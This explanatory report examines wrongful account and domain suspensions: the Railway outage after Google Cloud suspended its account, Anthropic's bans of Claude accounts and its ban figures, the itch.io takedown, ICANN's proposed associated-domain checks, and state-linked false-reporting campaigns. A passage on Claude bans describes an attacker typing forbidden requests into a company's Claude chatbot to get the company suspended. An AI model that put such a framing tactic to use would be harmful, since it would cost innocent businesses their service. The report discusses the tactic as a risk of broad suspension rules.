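The reported start times for the suspension conflict. In the timeline, the failures began at 22:10 and engineers had found the cause by 22:19, but elsewhere Khanduri and De Arkland date the suspension to 22:20. If the suspension caused the first failures, Google must have suspended the account by about 22:10, and the suspension lasted at least 19 minutes. Counting from 22:20 gives the nine minutes that TechRadar reports. On either count, the suspension lasted for less than 5% of the outage.

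Accounts of Google's response also differ. Railway complained that Google Cloud took nearly an hour to engage, but according to the timeline, Railway's account manager at Google was involved by 22:22 and access was restored seven minutes later. Railway may have meant engineers who could help with the recovery, which took much longer than lifting the suspension.

Lifting the suspension gave Railway permission to use its machines again but did not restart them. Disks, machines and networking each needed separate recovery, and they depended on one another. All the disks were ready at 23:54, but Railway could make little use of them until Google Cloud's network recovered more than an hour and a half later. Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting to hear whether that delay was Google's fault.

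The damage also kept spreading after Google had restored access. Railway ran customers' software in its own data centres and on Amazon's cloud as well as on Google's, and the machines outside Google Cloud kept working. But a visitor's request first has to pass through an edge proxy, which looks up where the software is running and forwards the request there. The proxies got this information from Railway's control plane, the central system that keeps track of where software is running, and the control plane ran on Google Cloud.

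Each proxy kept a temporary copy of the directions, called a cache, so at first visitors could still reach software outside Google Cloud. The caches began to expire at 22:35, six minutes after Google had lifted the suspension. The control plane was still down, so the proxies could not fetch new copies, and visitors began to see "not found" errors for software that was running normally. At the worst point, nobody could reach any customer's software in any region.

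Railway's recovery then set off another company's automated defences. Many of Railway's customers log in through GitHub, a service where developers store code, and Railway also relies on GitHub to learn when they have changed their code. The outage had emptied Railway's caches, so its systems sent GitHub a burst of requests. GitHub rate-limited Railway, capping the number of requests it would accept, and some customers could not log in even though Railway was coming back. To GitHub, a legitimate company recovering from an outage may have looked much like a faulty or hostile program.

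Customers had few ways to help themselves. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) explains that they could get their database backups only through the dashboard and the API (the interface that lets programs control the service), and both were down. One customer reported an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. A business that keeps its backups with the same host as its live data may lose access to both in a single suspension.

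### Why Railway's spare machines did not help

Railway had prepared for failures by running its control plane in several of Google Cloud's zones, which are separate groups of machines. It had tested this setup in rehearsal and with live traffic, and could lose several machines without customers noticing. But the machines in every zone belonged to the same Google account, so the suspension took them all out together and left no spares to take over.

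The Stack cites an earlier case in which a second location gave no protection. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the entire private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian investment firm, in two regions. Google's staff had left a setting blank, which gave the private cloud a fixed term, after which it was automatically deleted. The two regions shared that setting, much as Railway's zones shared one account, though no abuse detector was involved.

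Railway accepted responsibility for letting one supplier's decision stop everything. It had moved most of its service to its own hardware in March 2025 but left its API and database on Google Cloud because it considered the risk acceptable. Railway also had earlier warnings. Its founder, Jake Cooper, said Google had automatically lowered Railway's quota in 2023, and Railway acknowledged in its review of an outage in February 2026 that single failures were spreading too far.

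Railway now plans to spread its database across its own data centres and Amazon's cloud, so that the remaining copies keep working if one provider becomes unavailable. It will also keep Google Cloud only as a backup for the systems that carry customers' traffic. These changes should make another suspension by Google much less damaging. But Railway would still depend on GitHub for many logins, and GitHub has blocked such logins before.

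### What Google has said about the cause

Google has not publicly explained why it suspended Railway. It had made no public statement about the cause when InfoQ covered the outage, and it did not answer The Stack's request for comment before publication. Khanduri and De Arkland call the suspension incorrect and attribute it to an automated action that covered many Google Cloud accounts. They say Google did not contact individual customers beforehand. They allow that their report may change after Google's internal review.

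Only TechRadar gives any of Google's side. It reports, without naming a source, that Google Cloud had found a surge in abuse across a large number of accounts. Much of this was cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money, often at someone else's expense. TechRadar also reports that Google had warned the affected users about suspicious activity and possible lockouts. That contradicts Railway's claim that Google didn't contact it, unless the warnings went to other customers or to an address that nobody at Railway was checking.

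The mining explanation is plausible because Railway runs its customers' code, and any mining they did on machines it rented from Google would have appeared under Railway's name. Google requires companies that host other people's content to take reasonable steps against abuse, such as publishing their rules and giving outsiders a way to report violations. But there is no public evidence that anyone was mining through Railway. If someone was, Railway was still a false positive, because the company itself was harmless.

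Google Cloud tells customers that it notifies those affected by abuse and tries to avoid disrupting critical work. In Railway's case, it failed to avoid disruption and probably also failed to give notice.

Google may have had strong evidence against most of the accounts it suspended that day, but it needed much stronger evidence against Railway, because wrongly suspending Railway would do far more harm. Suppose that leaving a miner active does 100 units of harm (H) and wrongly suspending a hobbyist's project does 25 (W). If suspending is right when the probability of abuse exceeds W / (W + H), Google should suspend the hobbyist once that probability passes 20%. If an account supports 100,000 such projects, wrongly suspending it does 2,500,000 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 99.996%. These numbers are invented, but no ordinary detector could meet that threshold.

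A large account can also do more harm if criminals take it over, which is a reason to act quickly and may justify stopping the particular machines that are mining. It does not justify switching off the control plane, the databases and everything else before calling the customer. Google may not have known what depended on Railway's account, but it knew the account brought in about $2 million a month. A rule requiring a person to review any account of that size before suspension would have covered Railway's.

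Spending is only a rough guide to how far a suspension reaches, however, and small customers can wait far longer for help. Google has said it usually answers appeals against suspensions of Google Cloud projects within two business days, whereas Railway got its account back seven minutes after filing its request. *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again* describes a slower recovery at SSLMate, which sells the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Twelve hours after the author lost access to the control console, Google sent automated emails saying it had "reinstated" the company's projects, but the console still did not work. Everything began working seven hours later. The author never learned why Google had suspended the account or how to prevent another suspension.

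SSLMate and Railway both found that a reinstated account may still be unusable, so a provider that judges the harm by the length of the suspension can badly underestimate it. Railway's outage lasted between 25 and 50 times as long as its suspension.

### Two companies that lost Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American financial technology company, for about 15 hours. An agricultural technology firm also lost access to Claude that month. Reports differ on whether this affected about 70 or about 110 users.

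A suspended company can reliably report when its staff lost access, how many complained and when access returned. It usually can't know what led to the ban, because only the provider sees the signal. The claim that a company did nothing wrong therefore rests largely on its own word. Belo quickly regained access, which suggests that Anthropic changed its mind about the suspension, but this doesn't show whether the original signal was baseless or concerned one of Belo's more than 60 employees.

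That distinction matters because when a whole company is suspended, one false positive cuts off everyone. Suppose every employee has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm in a given year. If Anthropic suspended only the employee concerned, each person's chance of wrongly losing access would also be 0.1%. If one alarm suspended everyone, each employee could also lose access because of a colleague's false alarm. With an equally accurate detector, the chance would then be about 5.8% in a company of 60 and 10.4% in a company of 110, assuming alarms at the same company were independent.

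A provider may sometimes have good reason to suspend a whole company. A banned employee could carry on through a colleague's account, and someone who has stolen the company's main credential may be able to create new accounts. These are reasons to suspend everyone briefly while someone contacts the company's administrator. Once the provider knows which account caused the alarm, it can usually let the others back in.

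Attackers could also exploit wide suspensions. If a company offers its customers a chatbot that runs on Claude, a stranger could type forbidden requests into it and hope that Anthropic blames the company. Nothing suggests that this happened in April. But a rule that suspends everyone over one person's messages would make such an attack easy, because the attacker would need to get only one account flagged.

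### Why the agents stop as well

Losing Claude for a day may be only a nuisance for people who use it to draft emails, since they can write the emails themselves, but companies that run AI agents on it lose more. An agent works in a loop. A program sends the model the task and the results so far, the model returns the next action, and the program carries it out. A long task can take hundreds of these exchanges.

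Each request carries a credential that identifies the customer's account. When the provider stops accepting that credential, every agent that uses it fails at its next step. The company's computers and the agents' tools may still work, but the agents can no longer decide how to use them. Railway's software on other clouds kept running for a while on saved directions, but an agent can't save decisions that the model hasn't made yet.

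A sudden stop can leave work half done. An agent that was moving customer records to a new database might leave some in the old one and some in the new. An agent that has delegated work to other agents may also leave them unable to continue. When the account is restored, somebody has to find out where each agent stopped and whether it can safely repeat its last step. Some steps, such as searches, are safe to repeat, but repeating a payment could charge a customer twice. Recovery can therefore take much longer than the suspension, as it did at Railway.

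How far a ban reaches depends on how the company has arranged its accounts. If the model provider's records put the staff's chat accounts and the company's agents under one organisation, a problem with either may stop both. Separate accounts help only if the provider doesn't link them, because it could disable every account it links to the company, as Meta did with the Instagram user's accounts.

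A second model provider is better protection, but a company has to prepare for the switch. It needs to keep the agents' instructions and records on its own machines, since a suspended customer may not be able to download them. It also has to test the agents on the other model, which may use tools differently or make different mistakes. Switching models won't help if another service the agent needs suspends the company. If an agent runs on Claude but reads email through a Google account, Google can also stop it by suspending that account.

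### Anthropic's figures on bans

Belo and the agricultural firm are two cases among millions. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. The figures for early 2025 come from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and those for early 2026 from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
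|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to about 63,000 a day. People cannot have reviewed that many accounts carefully, so software must have made most of the decisions. Appeals rose at about the same pace as bans, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold.

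Anthropic does not explain the increase. It may now ban people on more grounds, or count more kinds of ban. In 2025 it said it acted against violations of its Usage Policy, which governs what people may do with Claude. By July 2026 it also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy, which governs where people may use its services. But this may only be a fuller description of what it already did.

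Anthropic's enforcement may also have become stricter. Before it went public, Anthropic told investors that tighter restrictions on customers who break its rules could slow its revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that such customers brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This revenue also gives Anthropic a financial reason to avoid careless bans.

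Child abuse material accounts for very little of the rise. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up about one in 750 of the total.

A flood of fake accounts could explain much more of the increase in bans, but it should also have reduced the share of bans that people appealed, because someone who creates accounts by the thousand has little reason to appeal against losing one. That share barely moved, from 3.6% to 3.5%. This is weak evidence against a flood, because software can file appeals as easily as it can open accounts, but many of the additional bans could have affected real people.

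The higher overturn rate is just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect less accurate bans, more generous reviews or a change in who appeals. The number of overturned bans is more informative. If Anthropic reversed them to correct mistakes, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, or about 230 per day of the half-year, although some of those bans may date from late 2025. That is equal to about 0.4% of all bans in the period. The true share of wrongful bans could be much higher, because more than 96% of bans led to no appeal.

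Anthropic's totals do not show how much disruption its mistaken bans caused. A ban on one person's unused account and a ban that stops a company's agents may each count as one, and it is unclear whether Belo's suspension added one account to the total or more than 60. Anthropic also does not publish how long people waited to get their accounts back. If all 42,000 accounts came back after 15 hours, as Belo's did, their owners lost about 26,000 days of use in total. If the typical wait was two weeks, they lost about 588,000. Anthropic presumably records when it bans and restores each account, so it could publish the typical wait without revealing how its detectors work.

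## Domains suspended after abuse reports: itch.io and ICANN's proposed rule

In December 2024, a complaint about one page on itch.io, an online shop for independent video games, took the whole site offline for about six hours. The site's owner had removed the page days earlier. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, is now considering a rule that would require a company that sold a domain used for abuse to investigate other domains linked to it.

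### Why suspending a domain removes a whole site

When someone types "itch.io" into a browser, the browser looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets the numeric address of the computers that run the site. A registrar sells domains and manages them for customers. A registry keeps the master list of domains with the same ending, such as .com or .io. A hosting company usually owns the computers that store the site's pages.

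A registrar can't remove a single page as a host can, because it controls only the domain. If it suspends the domain, the pages still exist, but nobody can reach them by name. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations* explains that a suspension also cuts off the domain's email and all its subdomains (sections with their own prefix, such as city.example.com). An owner whose only email address uses the domain may not receive the registrar's explanation.

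### How itch.io lost its domain

The reported page was about *Funko Fusion*, a video game based on the toy company Funko's figurines. Funko uses a contractor, BrandShield, to search the web for misuse of its brand. BrandShield's software found the page, and BrandShield reported it to both itch.io's host, Linode, and its registrar, iwantmyname.

Aftermath's *Itch Goes Down, Blames...The Company That Makes Funko Pops* reproduces a post by Leaf Corcoran, who founded and runs itch.io. Corcoran wrote that the reports reached him five or six days before the outage. He thought they were unfair, but he removed the page, disabled the account of the user who had made it, and told both companies. Linode confirmed this and closed the case, but he heard nothing from iwantmyname.

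Then he got an alert that itch.io was down, and he found that the domain's status kept it out of the directory. He emailed the registrar's abuse and support addresses, got no reply, and complained on social media. The domain was working again by 7 a.m. Eastern time on 9 December, according to Techdirt's *IP Slapstick*. Until then, visitors could still reach the site by typing its numeric address, but few would have known it. Developers who sell their games through itch.io also lost several hours of possible sales, as PC Gamer pointed out in *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko*.

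Funko and BrandShield both denied asking for the whole of itch.io to be taken down, according to statements collected in Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024). Funko said the page imitated the *Funko Fusion* development website and that its contractor had asked for the removal of that page alone. BrandShield said it had reported a single address and that the service providers had chosen to take down the whole site. BrandShield's chief executive, Yoav Keren, said in a statement quoted in Stevivor's *itch.io says Funko used “trash AI powered” report to take it offline* that the company's AI only detects possible threats, and that its security staff and lawyers decide what to do about them.

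The registrar, iwantmyname, blamed Corcoran, saying it had restored the domain after the domain's owner "finally responded to our notice", according to PinkNews' *Itch.io says it was shut down by Funko* (2024). Corcoran had replied days earlier, but the registrar's owner later told him that the company had never received his reply and had taken the domain down for that reason, according to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Itch.io Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*.

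Corcoran was angriest with BrandShield. He believed it had alleged "fraud and phishing" because that gets a faster response than a copyright or trademark complaint. Phishing means tricking people into revealing sensitive information, such as passwords. By Corcoran's description, the page had screenshots of the game and links to its official site, which is not phishing. A page that passes for an official site could be a first step towards phishing, but neither Funko nor BrandShield explained in its statement what information this page was meant to steal.

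BrandShield advertises that it detects and removes brand impersonations "with over 98% success". This measures how often pages come down, not how often they should have. Corcoran removed the fan page because he didn't think it was worth a fight, so its removal would presumably count as a success.

Still, BrandShield's allegation took the site down only because iwantmyname suspended the whole domain, apparently without anyone checking whether the reported page was still there. Linode received a report of the same page and closed the case once the page was gone. Corcoran guessed that nobody had closed the registrar's ticket and that software had disabled the domain after a set number of days. The registrar has not confirmed this, but it fits the owner's explanation.

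A rule of that kind makes silence a reason to suspend, even though an honest owner whose reply gets lost looks the same as a criminal who ignores the notice. Corcoran said he received no warning in the five days between his reply and the outage. A second message might have revealed that his reply had gone missing, and checking the page would have resolved the question without another message.

It is also unclear who disabled the domain. Corcoran saw the status "serverHold" in iwantmyname's control panel. According to ICANN's *EPP Status Codes*, only a registry sets that status, and a registrar's own suspension appears as "clientHold". Perhaps iwantmyname asked the .io registry to disable the domain, or perhaps its control panel used the wrong label. If the registry disabled it, two companies had a chance to notice beforehand that they were disabling a very large site over one page.

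### What registrars have had to do since 2024

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contract with registrars has required them to act promptly when they have "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for DNS abuse. They must do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse. DNS abuse means phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people to a false site), and spam that delivers any of these.

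Trademark and copyright complaints are not on that list, so the registrar has no such duty to act on them promptly. Someone who describes a trademark dispute as phishing moves it into a category where the registrar must do so. The false label may also do harm without automation, since a hurried employee is likely to treat an accusation of fraud as urgent.

Actionable evidence is enough information for the registrar to reasonably conclude that the abuse is happening, so an accusation alone does not qualify. If a report is incomplete, the registrar still has to investigate, and ICANN suggests looking at the reported page and the customer's account. The registrar must also consider the damage that a suspension would do to innocent people. ICANN sets no deadline, because a fixed one would be too slow for some cases and too fast for others.

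ICANN gives two examples of a good response, and itch.io is much closer to the second:

| | New domain imitating a bank | Car dealership franchise | itch.io |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Five days | Three years | Site launched in 2013 |
| Other content | None | Company email and franchisees' sites | More than 200,000 games |
| Reported problem | The only page asks for bank logins | One franchisee's subdomain has a phishing page | One fan page, allegedly for phishing |
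| Response | Registrar suspends the domain | Registrar asks the owner to remove the page by a set date | Owner removes the page, and the domain goes down anyway |

The 2024 duty, however, did not apply to itch.io, because it covers generic endings such as .com. Simon Willison, a programmer who owns a .io domain, explains that .io is a country-code ending assigned to the British Indian Ocean Territory. ICANN's contract therefore did not require iwantmyname to act on the page, and its examples only show how a careful registrar would have handled the complaint.

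ICANN enforces the duty where it does apply. *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, by the registrar NiceNIC, cites ICANN's count of nearly 530 investigations in the first two years, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive domains.

Registrars can't simply warn every customer before suspending a domain, as one of ICANN's cases shows. According to Domain Incite, ICANN accused the Estonian registrar Trustname of confirming that a customer's domain was spreading malware and then giving the customer three days to move it to another registrar. A registrar can lock a domain to prevent a transfer, but the malware would keep spreading during the warning period. Advance warning makes more sense for a long-established site with one suspicious page than for a five-day-old domain that contains only a fake bank login.

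### The case for checking a customer's other domains

The 2024 duty applies to one domain at a time. If a criminal owns 100 phishing domains and someone reports one, the registrar must deal with that one but has no contractual duty to look at the other 99. ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) argued for a new rule because malicious domains often belong to campaigns of dozens or hundreds. Alvarez and Hughes, in *Moving Beyond Associated Domain Checks*, make the same argument on behalf of a security company and a coalition of rights holders. They welcome checks on associated domains but think ICANN should also ban short-term leasing of domains.

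An example with invented numbers shows how much a check could help. Suppose a criminal runs 100 phishing sites through one registrar and the public reports five of them a day. If the registrar suspends only the reported sites, the last one survives until the twentieth day. If the registrar used the first day's reports to find and suspend 80 of the remaining 95, the last 15 would be gone by the fourth day. This would protect most of the people whom the sites would have robbed in the following two weeks.

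The idea has wide support. The 27 comments covered in ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) were favourable overall. Even the registrar EuroDNS, in *ICANN 85 Mumbai*, accepted that checking the other domains in the same account adds little burden, though it wanted careful limits.

Looking at associated domains is also statistically sound, because abusive domains make up a far larger share of a known phisher's account than of domains in general. A detector might catch 99% of abusive domains and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. If 60% of the domains in the account are abusive, about 99.9% of the domains it flags there will be abusive. If the domains are linked only by a popular hosting company, and 1% of them are abusive, that figure drops to about 91%.

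But those figures assume that the registrar examines each domain. If it suspends every domain associated with the first, its precision equals the base rate, which is 60% in the phisher's account and 1% among the hosting company's customers. So the merits of the rule depend heavily on whether registrars investigate associated domains before suspending them.

### What the August 2026 proposal requires

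A working group of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic domains, set out its proposal in the *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report*, dated 18 August 2026. The group calls the new investigation an associated domain check.

The proposed rule applies when a registrar has actionable evidence that a customer is using a domain for DNS abuse. The evidence can come from the registrar's own monitoring or from an outsider's report, and it can concern abuse that has already stopped. An unsubstantiated report or a prediction of future abuse is not enough. The rule also excludes compromised domains, meaning legitimate domains that someone else has exploited without the owner's knowledge. A shop whose website a phisher has hacked should therefore not have its other domains investigated, provided the registrar recognises the hack.

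The registrar must then look for associated domains, but the working group deliberately left the meaning of "associated" flexible. Relevant signs include a shared account or customer, similar names, the same technical infrastructure, and other patterns typical of a campaign. No single sign is decisive in every case. The registrar only has to use information it can reasonably access and check domains it manages. A criminal can therefore weaken the rule by spreading domains across several registrars.

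After finding associated domains, the registrar must reasonably investigate whether they are also being used for abuse. The proposal does not require the registrar to suspend them, and the working group wanted to keep investigation separate from any later action. If the registrar finds actionable evidence against another domain, the 2024 duty applies to that domain too, and the registrar may have to suspend it.

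The proposal is less clear about domains that a criminal has bought but not yet used. The required investigation concerns domains in use for abuse, but the working group also describes the check as a way to find domains registered for abuse. An unused domain offers little evidence of its purpose, so a registrar that suspends one is relying almost entirely on the domain's connection to the others. An investor's unused domains can look much like a phisher's.

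The checks could also make a malicious report more harmful. At present, the target of a false but convincing report can lose one domain. If the report also prompts a careless check, the target could lose every domain in the account.

### Safeguards without an appeal

The working group advises registrars to consider the risk of "over-association", or linking innocent people to criminals. This can happen when unrelated customers buy through the same reseller or hide their details behind the same privacy service. The group also says registrars should not assume that one person controls all the domains that share a few characteristics, and should consider how their actions would affect the owners.

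These precautions are sensible, but they are in the implementation guidance, which registrars may depart from for valid reasons. ISPCP, which represents internet providers, had asked for an explicit statement that shared hosting alone does not establish association, but the guidance gives only the general warning.

Registrars would have to keep records of what triggered each check, what they reviewed and what they did about the associated domains. ICANN could ask for those records, but the proposal does not require registrars to show them to the customer. It also does not require them to offer an appeal or any way to complain.

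The working group's instructions included a question about remedies for domain owners harmed by the checks. According to ICANN's *DNS Abuse PDP1-May18* (2026), a transcript of one of the group's meetings, the group heard that existing remedies might not be transparent enough. Other participants thought remedies for suspensions were outside its remit and belonged in later work. Marc Trachtenberg, a lawyer who represents intellectual property interests in the group, called the measure "just a domain check".

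He has a point, since checking a domain does its owner little harm. But the checks are meant to find more domains to act against, and a registrar that runs more checks will probably suspend more harmless domains too. If the remedy for those suspensions has to wait for a separate process, owners will face the added risk before the remedy is in place.

Some kind of remedy had support beyond the rule's critics. The ICANN Business Constituency (2026) wanted mandatory checks with deadlines, but also wanted domain owners to have recourse. NCSG (2025), which represents non-commercial users, was more worried. It warned of disproportionate suspensions and wanted owners to be told of the case against them and given a real chance to respond.

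ICANN would review the rule after two years. ICANN's *DNS Abuse PDP1-Jun01* (2026) records an early suggestion to count suspensions and adjust the policy if there was evidence of "systematic over-enforcement". Under the vaguer August proposal, ICANN would ask whether the rule is achieving its purpose and what could be improved. The three stated purposes are consistent checks, enforceable duties and faster disruption of abuse, and they don't include avoiding wrongful suspensions. The At-Large Advisory Committee, which speaks for individual internet users, objected to declaring full consensus on the guidance on safeguards and the two-year review.

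The public had 40 days to comment. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* reports that the working group planned to start reviewing the comments at ICANN's next meeting, in Bali. In ICANN's *DNS Abuse PDP1-Jun29* (2026), the working group's chair, Paul McGrady, said he hoped to finish or nearly finish a draft of the final report there, over four sessions. It is not yet clear whether the group managed this or whether it added a right to complain. The GNSO Council and then ICANN's Board would still have to approve the rule, and EuroDNS mentions December 2027 as the target for putting it into effect.

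### Seventy-three domains under one notice

Some registrars already check associated domains voluntarily. On 2 July 2026, Farzaneh Badii, who represents non-commercial users in the working group, emailed the other members what she called a real example of such a check going wrong. Marc Trachtenberg's reply (2026), *when ADC leads to bulk suspension and sweeps in innocent registrants*, includes her full email.

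A registrar disabled 73 domains with a single notice and locked the customer's account. It told the customer that the account posed "a high risk" and that the domains appeared to have been registered recently for abuse. It did not say what kind of abuse it suspected or give evidence about any particular domain. The registrar allowed no appeal and said its decision was "final and will not be reversed".

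At least four of the domains reportedly did not belong to the customer and had never been in the account. Badii also said that many of the others were short names or dictionary words, the kind people buy to resell.

The email gives only the customer's side, secondhand, and Badii did not name the registrar or list the domains, although she offered to share both. Attractive names don't prove that the customer was innocent, because a phisher might want them too. The four misattributed domains are better evidence of a mistake, because if they belonged to someone else, the registrar's matching was wrong regardless of what the customer had done with the other 69. The registrar may also have sent the notice to the wrong person, leaving the real owners of those four domains with no explanation.

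An appeal could have caught this error easily, since the registrar would only have had to look up who owned the four domains. Badii wanted registrars to give customers some way to complain about a suspension. She said that a form would be enough and that the rule could require it in one sentence, but the August proposal includes no such requirement.

### What over-suspending costs a registrar

Badii argued that the problem should be clear without an example, because registrars that ignore abuse risk penalties and a bad reputation but lose almost nothing by suspending too many domains. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to use software to suspend domains in bulk, without examining each one.

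Trachtenberg disagreed. A registrar that suspends an innocent customer loses the renewal fees and probably the customer. It also faces compliance costs, and no registrar wants to be known for suspending customers arbitrarily.

These costs are much smaller than the customer's. Suppose that wrongly suspending a small online shop costs the registrar $50 in lost business, while ignoring a phishing site costs it $450 in trouble with ICANN. By the W / (W + H) rule, a registrar that counts only its own losses should suspend once the probability of abuse exceeds 10%. If it also counted $5,000 that the shop would lose and $5,000 that the phishing site would steal from its victims, the threshold would rise to about 48%. The figures are invented, but they show how a registrar can have a reason to avoid wrongful suspensions and still make far too many.

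The risk to a registrar's reputation deters wrongful suspensions more when the victim is famous. The itch.io outage brought iwantmyname a lot of bad publicity, and one Slashdot commenter asked which registrar would be safest from a spurious takedown. The registrar in Badii's example has had no such publicity, because she did not name it in her email.

ICANN's enforcement also mainly encourages suspension. Its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) describes a plan to review companies where abuse is concentrated or the response is slow. This is a reasonable way to find negligent registrars, but a registrar can improve on both measures by suspending more domains more quickly, even if some are not abusive. If ICANN also looked at how often registrars had to restore domains and how long that took, registrars would have less to gain from careless suspensions.

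### What the error figures can't show

Two companies have published figures that seem to show how often they suspend domains by mistake. XYZ, the registry for .xyz, puts its false positive rate at under 0.01%. NiceNIC's figures for April 2026 are 10,314 domains reported, 8,160 paused and 350 restored.

The meaning of XYZ's percentage depends on whether it is a share of harmless domains or of suspensions. Suppose a registry has 5,000,000 harmless domains and suspends 10,000 in a year. If it wrongly suspends 0.01% of its harmless domains, it makes 500 mistakes, or 5% of its suspensions. If 0.01% of its suspensions are wrong, it makes one mistake. The registry could advertise the same figure in either case, but a suspended customer would have good reason to distrust it in the first.

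Whichever way XYZ counts, it can count only the mistakes it discovers.

NiceNIC's numbers are more informative because they include the number of domains it paused. It paused 79% of the reported domains, and the 350 it restored are about 4.3% of those it paused. That is hundreds of times XYZ's figure, but the gap may come from how the companies count. If NiceNIC had 3.5 million harmless domains and all 350 restorations corrected mistakes, it could also claim a false positive rate of 0.01%.

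The 4.3%, like an overturn rate, is not an error rate. NiceNIC may have restored some domains because their owners had cleaned up a hacked site, and those pauses may have been justified. The roughly 7,810 domains that stayed paused may also include harmless ones.

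## Coordinated false reporting in Pakistan, Tanzania and China

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers and journalists documented three campaigns to silence critics by reporting them to social media companies. They confirmed account suspensions only in the Tanzanian case. In China, platforms removed posts, and in Pakistan nobody outside Facebook could tell whether the reports had any effect.

### Volume and evidence

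Some attackers send so many reports that the case passes a report threshold or moves up the queue for review. Moving up the queue can itself cause harm. If reviewers wrongly suspend 2% of the innocent accounts they look at, an innocent account that 200 people report may face a 2% risk of suspension that it would have avoided if nobody had reported it.

Other attackers rely on forged or misleading evidence, and a single report can succeed if it invokes a rule that obliges the service to act. They often use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that protects platforms from liability for their users' copyright violations if the platforms promptly remove material after a proper complaint. Removing the material carries very little risk for a platform, whereas investigating first takes time and could lead to a lawsuit.

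In early 2021, the American web host DigitalOcean took the whole Ghana Business News site offline for about four hours because of two copyright complaints about one article, according to *How U.S. copyright law and fake Gmail accounts were used to censor* (2021) by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group. The complaints accused the site of republishing an investigation into Kenya's gambling industry without permission. The campaign behind them targeted several news sites and used email addresses in the names of the investigation's authors.

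The three campaigns differed in their methods and in how much outsiders could confirm:

| | Pakistan, 2020 | Tanzania, 2020 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Critics of Islam, the government or the army, and Ahmadi Muslims | Activists and an opposition politician | Posts that embarrassed a local government |
| Rule invoked | Hate speech, fake accounts | US copyright law | Almost any |
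| Main method | Volume | Forged evidence | Volume |
| Proof of coordination | Members' own instructions | False dates, shared phone number | Researchers watched it |
| Confirmed result | None | Twitter suspended at least two accounts | Platforms removed 286 posts in a week |

### Pakistan: 208 missing accounts

On 31 August 2020, Facebook removed 453 accounts, 103 pages, 78 groups and 107 Instagram accounts that it traced to individuals in Pakistan. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020) examines the part of this network that Facebook shared with the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research programme on online abuse.

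Since May, members had been urging one another to report accounts they considered hostile to Islam, to Pakistan's government or to its army. They also reported Ahmadi Muslims, a religious minority that faces violence in Pakistan. The reports often accused the target of hate speech or of running a fake account.

The coordination was easy to establish because the members had put their target lists and rules in writing. Leaders chose targets in small private groups, then posted lists of up to 80 profiles in larger groups, with links to Facebook's report form. Group rules required members to report only from fake accounts and to have at least two each, so 100 members could look like 200 complainants. Some members also used a browser extension that filed reports automatically.

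The number of people who took part is unclear. The groups had 1.1 million member accounts in total, but the largest, with more than 300,000, was a fan group for Indian paramilitary forces. The researchers could not determine the purpose of such groups.

The network claimed more than 200 successes. Grossman and colleagues found 208 reported accounts offline, but they could not tell why. Many of these accounts appeared to have broken Facebook's rules by using intentionally insulting fake names. Two prominent targets, the human rights activist Mohammad Jibran Nasir and an Ahmadi association, still had their accounts.

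The figure of 208 is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts the network reported and how many would have disappeared anyway. Suppose it reported 2,000, so that about 10% of them went offline. If 10% of similar accounts that nobody reported also went offline, the campaign achieved nothing. Only Facebook has the records that could settle this.

If Facebook suspended an account because its insulting name broke the rules, the report was malicious but accurate, and the suspension was not a false positive. The campaign could still have done harm, because critics of Islam might lose their accounts over names that Facebook would not have noticed on other accounts. An audit that checked only whether each suspension followed the rules would not detect this harm.

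### Tanzania: forged copyright complaints

Shortly before Tanzania's election on 28 October 2020, fake accounts accused government critics of stealing tweets the critics had written themselves. *The New Copyright Trolls* (Grossman, Giles and colleagues, 2021) describes how the attackers copied the tweets onto websites, gave the copies false earlier dates and complained to Twitter that the originals violated their copyright.

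Twitter announced in December 2021 that it had suspended the network of 268 accounts. It said that many of the accounts posing as Africans had previously posed as Russians, which suggests that someone had outsourced part of the work to a Russian-speaking country. The published evidence does not establish who ordered the work.

The main target was Kigogo, an anonymous account with hundreds of thousands of followers that shares inside information about Tanzania's elite. An opposition politician was also targeted, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Venezuela, Mexico, Tanzania, and China*.

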